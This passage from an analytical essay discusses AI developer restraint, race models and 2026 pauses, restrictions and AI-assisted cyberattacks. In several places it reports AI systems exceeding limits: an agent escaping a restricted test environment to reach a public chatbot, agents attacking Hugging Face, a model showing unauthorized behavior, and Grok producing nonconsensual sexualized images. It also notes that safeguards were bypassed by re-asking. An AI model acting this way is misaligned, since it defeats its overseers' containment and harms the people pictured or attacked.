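The delay may be longer than the measured lag, because followers learn from leaders. In Gan's two-country model, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and needs twelve months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The catch-up formula from earlier gives much longer delays for followers with few chips, though recent followers have been faster than it predicts.

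A developer that is ahead can slow down and use its advantage for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." A developer without a lead can make a smaller contribution by dropping out of the race and doing safety research that other developers can use. Carlsmith thinks the most important use of extra time is research on aligning AI systems, and he hopes AI systems can do much of it themselves. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so many trustworthy AI researchers might accomplish far more in a few months than humans would, which would make even a short lead valuable.

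Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to increase human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, so a lead of eight months, or even two years, would be far too short.

For misuse, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar opportunity in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This "adaptation buffer" is the time between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. She argues that trying to permanently stop such abilities from spreading would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary hardware became cheaper. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

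Toner suggests using the buffer to prepare. Power companies could rebuild their computer security before attackers have the new tools, and software makers could use the best available models to build defenses. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

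Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by testing for dangerous abilities to give earlier warning. Restrictions adopted by only some developers contribute to the delay, which is one reason partial adoption may be worthwhile even against misuse.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It therefore recommends also reducing the harm that a given ability causes once it has spread. In the basic formula, restriction lowers *k* and this adaptation lowers *p*. Lowering *p* also brings the situation closer to the left-hand column of the first table, where each new adopter makes a noticeable difference.

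Toner limits her argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that they would succeed. She also doubts that the buffers would be long enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

### Whether anyone uses the time

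One objection is that delay doesn't help if nobody uses the extra time to prepare. A world unprepared for a dangerous system in 2028 may be just as unprepared in 2030.

In Gan's two-country model, the leader's year of safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 29 percent. If the leader spends that year serving customers instead, the chance falls only to 71 percent.

Delay can even increase total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a system in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger system. Slower development prolongs the first danger without reducing the second. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching an 18-month period of rapid progress to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

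Early pauses are an exception because systems are not yet very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk. The developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so when work resumes, it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. But this assumes that rapid advances are no more dangerous than slow ones of the same size. Many people who worry about pauses think rapid advances are more dangerous, and fear a sudden jump when the unused computing power is put to use.

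One reply to the objection is that postponing a catastrophe is valuable in itself. If a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, a two-year delay would give everyone alive two more years. That benefit is real, but a delay is hardly a safety strategy if the catastrophe still happens.

A better reply is that people will probably use the time and don't need to achieve much with it. Carlsmith compares the benefits of delay with its harms, assuming that safe superintelligence would otherwise arrive sooner and prevent other deaths and disasters. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. On these figures, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least the first few years, when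 researchers can make the simplest discoveries.

His calculation assumes that everybody slows down. Under partial adoption, the remaining danger comes from the holdout, so the other developers' safety research helps only if it produces better defenses or changes what the holdout builds. Developers must also be willing to do that research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, which suggests at least one leading company would try.

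Sharing safety research may matter as much as doing it. In the version of Gan's two-country model where the follower stays dangerous after the leader has finished, a one-year pause by the leader for safety research leaves the total risk at 94 percent. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the same pause lowers the total to 47 percent. A developer that refuses to slow down might still accept a free method that makes its own systems easier to control, particularly if the method reduces performance only slightly.

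## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

The calculations above mostly treat other developers' behavior as fixed, but a company that restricts its systems changes the competition. Its rivals may take the chance to overtake it, or they may relax because they have less to fear from it. They may also copy its restrictions.

### What a developer risks by holding back

A developer that delays a model has to keep selling an older one. Customers who want the best system may leave, and so may researchers who want to work on it. The developer may also lose influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can do more than a follower to move the others toward better safety practices. He calls this a "race to the top".

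Restraint can also attract recruits. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that a company that stays ahead in order to set an example also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place. If so, a developer that gives up the lead loses only part of its influence.

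### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple model to study how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because nobody builds their systems.

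A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

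*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

More teams make this worse. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, but cutting corners improves its chances of winning as much as before. The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, using the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge.

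| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to guard against the runner-up. Suppose the leader's safety level is *s* and the runner-up is behind by Δ. To win, the runner-up must accept a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete if the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses that level,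 so it is less careful when its lead is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60 percent.

Adding teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 22 percent.

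The AI industry of 2026 looks most like the case in which capabilities are public. Companies publish test scores within hours of a release, and everyone knows roughly who is ahead. In the model, knowing who is ahead is harmful, but well-meaning developers who pooled information about how dangerous the systems are would make fewer mistakes, as the discussion of the unilateralist's curse showed.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, and somebody always builds the AI. In a later model, *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), developers gradually copy the most successful strategy, and unsafe developers risk suffering a setback or getting caught. When developers can win the race quickly, those who ignore safety do better, but society is worse off. When winning takes a long time, unsafe development does not always spread, and under some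 conditions society would even benefit from more risk-taking.

### Whether restraint hands the frontier to the careless

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, has raised a well-known objection to slowing down, which is that the developers most willing to hold back are the ones who already worry about safety. If they hold back, the most advanced systems will come from developers who worry less.

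A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the illustrative example of a company that thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company develops it, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. To that company, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely.

Stopping reduces the chance of a good outcome by less than it first appears, because a company that continues may not finish first anyway. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 percent when it continues and 60 percent when it stops. Stopping would be worthwhile if it raised the rivals' chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 points, perhaps because they felt less pressure to hurry or used the company's safety research. The comparison also depends on how accurately the company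 judges itself, and most companies probably think they are more careful than their rivals.

The risk therefore depends crucially on how much the rivals change their behavior. Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate what happens when one team openly commits to complete safety, but their assumptions allow the calculation. The table covers two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability. It compares the chance of disaster when the careful team chooses a safety level of 0.5 with the chance when it commits to 1.

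| What the rival does | Careful team at 0.5 | Careful team at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what is best for itself | 50% | 12% |
| Always stays at 0.5 | 50% | 44% |
| Never takes precautions | 94% | 100% |

In the top row, the rival responds to the commitment by raising its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. It no longer has to cut corners to have a good chance of winning, and it also wants to avoid a disaster. The careful team loses the frontier to its rival more often, winning only a third of the time instead of half, but the world is still much safer.

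The bottom row supports Shah. If the rival ignores all danger, the careful team does a little good by staying in the race, because it sometimes wins, but the chance of disaster is still 94 percent. The objection is most persuasive when the rival is much less careful than the company holding back and would not change its behavior in response.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often assume AI developers are in a race without showing that the incentives are those of a race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off armed whatever the other does. But if the first powerful AI is likely to kill everyone, including its makers, there is no advantage in building it first. A developer that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, even if its rivals kept going.

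Grace is right that the burden of proof should fall on whoever says a race is unavoidable. But developers respond to the incentives they believe they have. Company leaders who put the chance of disaster at 1 percent will think a race is worth winning even if Grace thinks winning would be disastrous, and the public statements of AI executives suggest that they disagree widely about the risk. Her argument is also stronger against racing to build the most dangerous systems than against racing to release the next product, which developers can reasonably expect to survive. So a race may be real for now even if winning it would eventually be disastrous.

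### How company safety policies treat rivals

Anthropic's policy shows how the objection can change what a company promises. In September 2023, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required it to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, and to pause if it did not, regardless of what other companies were doing.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research on the best systems.

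In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

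The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds nonbinding public safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic still commits to delay while it has a significant lead. The section on agreements covers this kind of conditional promise.

Critics replied that gathering information about a danger does not stop a company from running into it. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. Ambiguous tests are also a strange reason to relax a commitment, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to be careful.

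The best argument for the change is that a promise no company could keep alone would eventually have been broken or quietly redefined. Anthropic says it could have made its later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Voluntary, nonbinding practices can also shape laws. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 version, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can set an example, but weaker evidence that rivals will follow a demanding one, because writing a policy is much easier than stopping work.

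OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already accounted for rivals' actions before Anthropic changed its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

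In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards have much less value to society unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The framework has no set procedure for deciding that other developers have not done so.

OpenAI's clause usefully requires it to stay stricter than its rival. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could start a decline in standards by adopting weaker safeguards than the other. But a third company with no such rule could start one, and it is easy to be stricter than a developer with almost no safeguards. All three policies give a single holdout some power to lower the standards of companies that would otherwise have been more careful. Partial adoption can therefore break down even if none of the careful companies changes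 its mind about the danger.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the leading developers to slow down in the second half of 2026. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work on the model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On August 18, it also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). That pause covered part of its training and was to last two weeks.

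OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for pacing development, the abilities of its model Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

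A more complete halt followed after September 20, when an agent in a restricted test environment found a way to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The halt applied only to internal research, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers continued as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. It resumed frontier training on October 1.

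During the halt, OpenAI also held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

Meanwhile Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. Anthropic committed to only one part of his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to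 an employee's. The rest required coordination with other companies and governments.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed its next generation of models. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He said he would extend the delay if progress was not satisfactory by January.

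Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, which delayed some launches. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

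### What the delays cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, so the company may now lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year ago.

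But a company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models and keep its products on the market. A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false announcement. Outsiders can't settle the question from the announcement alone, but evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

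Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under the race argument, one would expect the shares to fall, but the rise is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan reported rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors and some experts doubted them, but they may have led investors to buy the shares.

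OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers by slowing Astra down. By September 11, people were using the model so much that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI did lose research time to its pauses, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, as Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

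Racing has drawbacks too, particularly for a company that depends on people who care about safety, since some of them may leave if it never holds back. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the delay, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and one of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

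### Whether anyone followed

Rivals voiced support. Elon Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals before the essay appeared. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

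Cases where one company's restraint caused another's are harder to find. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures and test results. Anthropic tightened its controls around the same time and, according to the Beijing report, suspended non-essential training, but it had its own incidents to deal with. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began moving about 150 engineers to security work in April, months before OpenAI's first pause. The two companies may have been reacting to similar problems rather than to each other.

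Still, neither company treated the other's pause as a chance to gain a permanent lead. OpenAI lost some weeks in August and September, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks from November. This looks a little like the top row of the table above, in which a developer becomes more careful when its rival does. OpenAI's slowdown may have made it easier for Anthropic to delay, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested. The commenter's other suggested reason was that the leading companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to learn from their models' outputs, and so worried less about those developers catching up.

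Google is a possible exception. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed the recent improvement in its Gemini models to AI helping build its successors, as Constantin noted. Amodei wants the industry to limit this process. Google could close some of the gap if it continued at full speed while Anthropic waited, though this won't be visible for months in a model that starts training in November.

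The motives of a leader who asks everyone to slow down are also open to question. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his first essay and was about to sell shares to the public. A universal slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The delay in November is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because Anthropic accepted the disadvantage without waiting for the others.

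These pauses set OpenAI and Anthropic back by weeks, while most of their rivals were months behind. They could therefore hold back without letting a much less careful developer take the lead, and the commercial damage was probably small. A year-long pause could give rivals time to catch up. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. He says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

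## What happened when only some developers restricted their systems

Several times since 2019, some developers have restricted an AI system while others offered a similar one without the restrictions. None of these cases came close to a catastrophe, but they show how quickly an unrestricted system appeared, who used it, and what the careful developers did with the time they gained.

### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

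In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on November 5.

On August 22, about six months after the announcement, two graduate students at Brown University became the first to publish their own model of the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced another copy in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI researchers and others. His decision made little difference once the Brown students published their model, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

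During the delay, outside researchers studied how extremists might use GPT-2 and whether readers believed its writing. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. In November, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Since little harm followed either release, the case is poor evidence about whether restriction works. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

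In April 2022, OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 to a limited group of users. It had removed many violent and sexual images from the training data, and it blocked requests for such images. Google described a similar system, Imagen, in May and kept it private. On August 22, the startup Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion. The program came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who could edit a little code could turn it off.

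OpenAI improved its filters while it limited access to DALL-E 2, but those filters had no effect on Stable Diffusion, which it didn't control. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, though it had been letting in more users since July and might have dropped the list anyway.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders favored openly published models that they could run on their own computers, where no company could see what they were making.

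### Sexualized images made with Grok

By 2025, most large AI companies refused to make sexual images of real people, but Elon Musk's xAI was much more permissive. In August it added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator, and in late December it gave users of the social network X an easy way to alter photos that other people had posted. Users could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to put a stranger in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

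The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times*, using a more conservative analysis, counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The two counts use different definitions, and neither measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

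In January 2026, after xAI had announced new limits on Grok, Reuters reporters gave the chatbot photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. But *Wired* had reported in December 2025 that some users were getting ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

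In this case the restrictions did not delay "nudifying", because unrestricted image models had been freely available for more than three years and many websites used them to offer it. Even so, Grok's account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January, according to a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. That was about 17 times as many as five other leading sites combined, which averaged 79 an hour each.

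Most of Grok's users were probably already on X and had not come from a stricter competitor. They saw other people's results there and could get their own for free in a few seconds. According to the *Times*, Grok's account posted about 300,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. It posted 4.4 million in the next nine days.

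On January 9, under pressure from several governments, xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Within a week, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters found that xAI's chatbot still complied with such requests in private, but the flood of public images had stopped. Partly restricting one system removed much of the visible abuse, even though every open-weight image model was still available.

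### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The most important restriction on hacking capabilities was Anthropic's decision on April 7, 2026, not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic argued that the industry needed time to prepare because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

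Anthropic restricted the model's deployment. According to its *Claude Project Glasswing*, the first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

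Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But Britain's AISI reported on April 30, only 23 days after the announcement, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. AISI had both models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, a difference that could easily be luck (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026).

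Anthropic's lead soon widened again. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The company's advantage therefore depended on which version AISI had tested. A developer can improve a model considerably without announcing a new one.

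OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private, though, so it could still monitor users, block requests and close accounts. A system that nobody could supervise took much longer to appear. When British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed.

Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was the first open-weight model to catch up. Moonshot published its weights on November 4. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Because Mythos 5 was an improved version of Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had probably reached Mythos Preview's level by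 November, almost seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April.

The restriction may have slowed developers trying to catch up, as well as attackers. The Decoder linked Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting flaws to accusations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. If those accusations are true, Moonshot could not have learned advanced hacking this way, because Anthropic never sold it answers that showed those skills. Any skills K3 did gain from distillation became available to everyone when Moonshot released its weights.

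Defenders used this time to fix software flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates by September. The volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October, and major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). It is unclear how many of these repairs came from Mythos Preview, because other models can find flaws too.

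Anthropic has since changed the restriction without dropping it. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that the company sells in two forms. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted security and biology researchers can use Mythos 5.2, which makes more of the model's abilities available. This lets the company serve ordinary customers without giving all of them expert hacking abilities, although the safety of the public version depends on how well its safeguards work.

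### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a partial restriction from a follower

Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the restriction removed about a sixth of the improvement.

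A cut of that size would hinder some attacks more than others. Suppose each step of an attack succeeds as often as the model does on the test. An attacker who must complete ten steps, with one try at each, would succeed 37 percent of the time with the original model and 12 percent with the restricted one. An attacker who needs only one step and has three independent tries would succeed more than 99 percent of the time with either model. Attackers who run software on their own machines can usually try again.

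The small effect is not surprising. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with complex software, because a model that understands a program well can also find its flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it much more training across hundreds of kinds of task. That broader training may well explain some of the 48-point rise that remained despite the restriction. A developer could remove more of the hacking ability by making the model worse at programming, but customers want programming ability more than almost anything else.

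Still, Moonshot chose the right type of restriction for an open-weight model, since it doesn't depend on monitoring users or on refusals, which users can train away. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. A missing skill is harder to restore, though someone with enough computing power and a collection of hacking examples could try.

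Moonshot's decision also suggests that developers can't be permanently divided into careful and careless ones. Moonshot is a holdout by Anthropic's standard, because it published a model that matched one Anthropic would sell only to vetted users. Yet it gave up some performance for safety even though no rival was holding back its own release in return. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connected the decision to growing fear of AI-powered attacks. A developer already willing to make a small sacrifice for safety may be easier to persuade than the simplest models of a race assume.

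### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs designed for testing a company's own defenses. These programs give a language model hacking tools and a memory, show it the results of each step, and let it choose the next one. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

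The most popular framework was Artex. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and it was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Other victims suffered anything from temporary outages to intruders gaining control of their systems. By December, some security companies were turning clients away because they lacked capacity, though others disagreed about how severe the problem was (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

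Attackers did not need the best models. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI make decisions, and one of its analysts told a conference that many were using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model for a way in, without explaining how to find one. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database requests.

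Price probably helped too. In AISI's July tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could try it against about 70 different targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, two months before anyone could download K3.1 Pro. That timing doesn't fit a simple account in which Anthropic restricted a dangerous model, Moonshot released an equivalent and attacks followed. The agency's statements also changed. On September 21 and November 3, British officials still had not seen a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in repairs. Perhaps the increase was small at first, or investigators recognized it only after looking back over several weeks of incidents.

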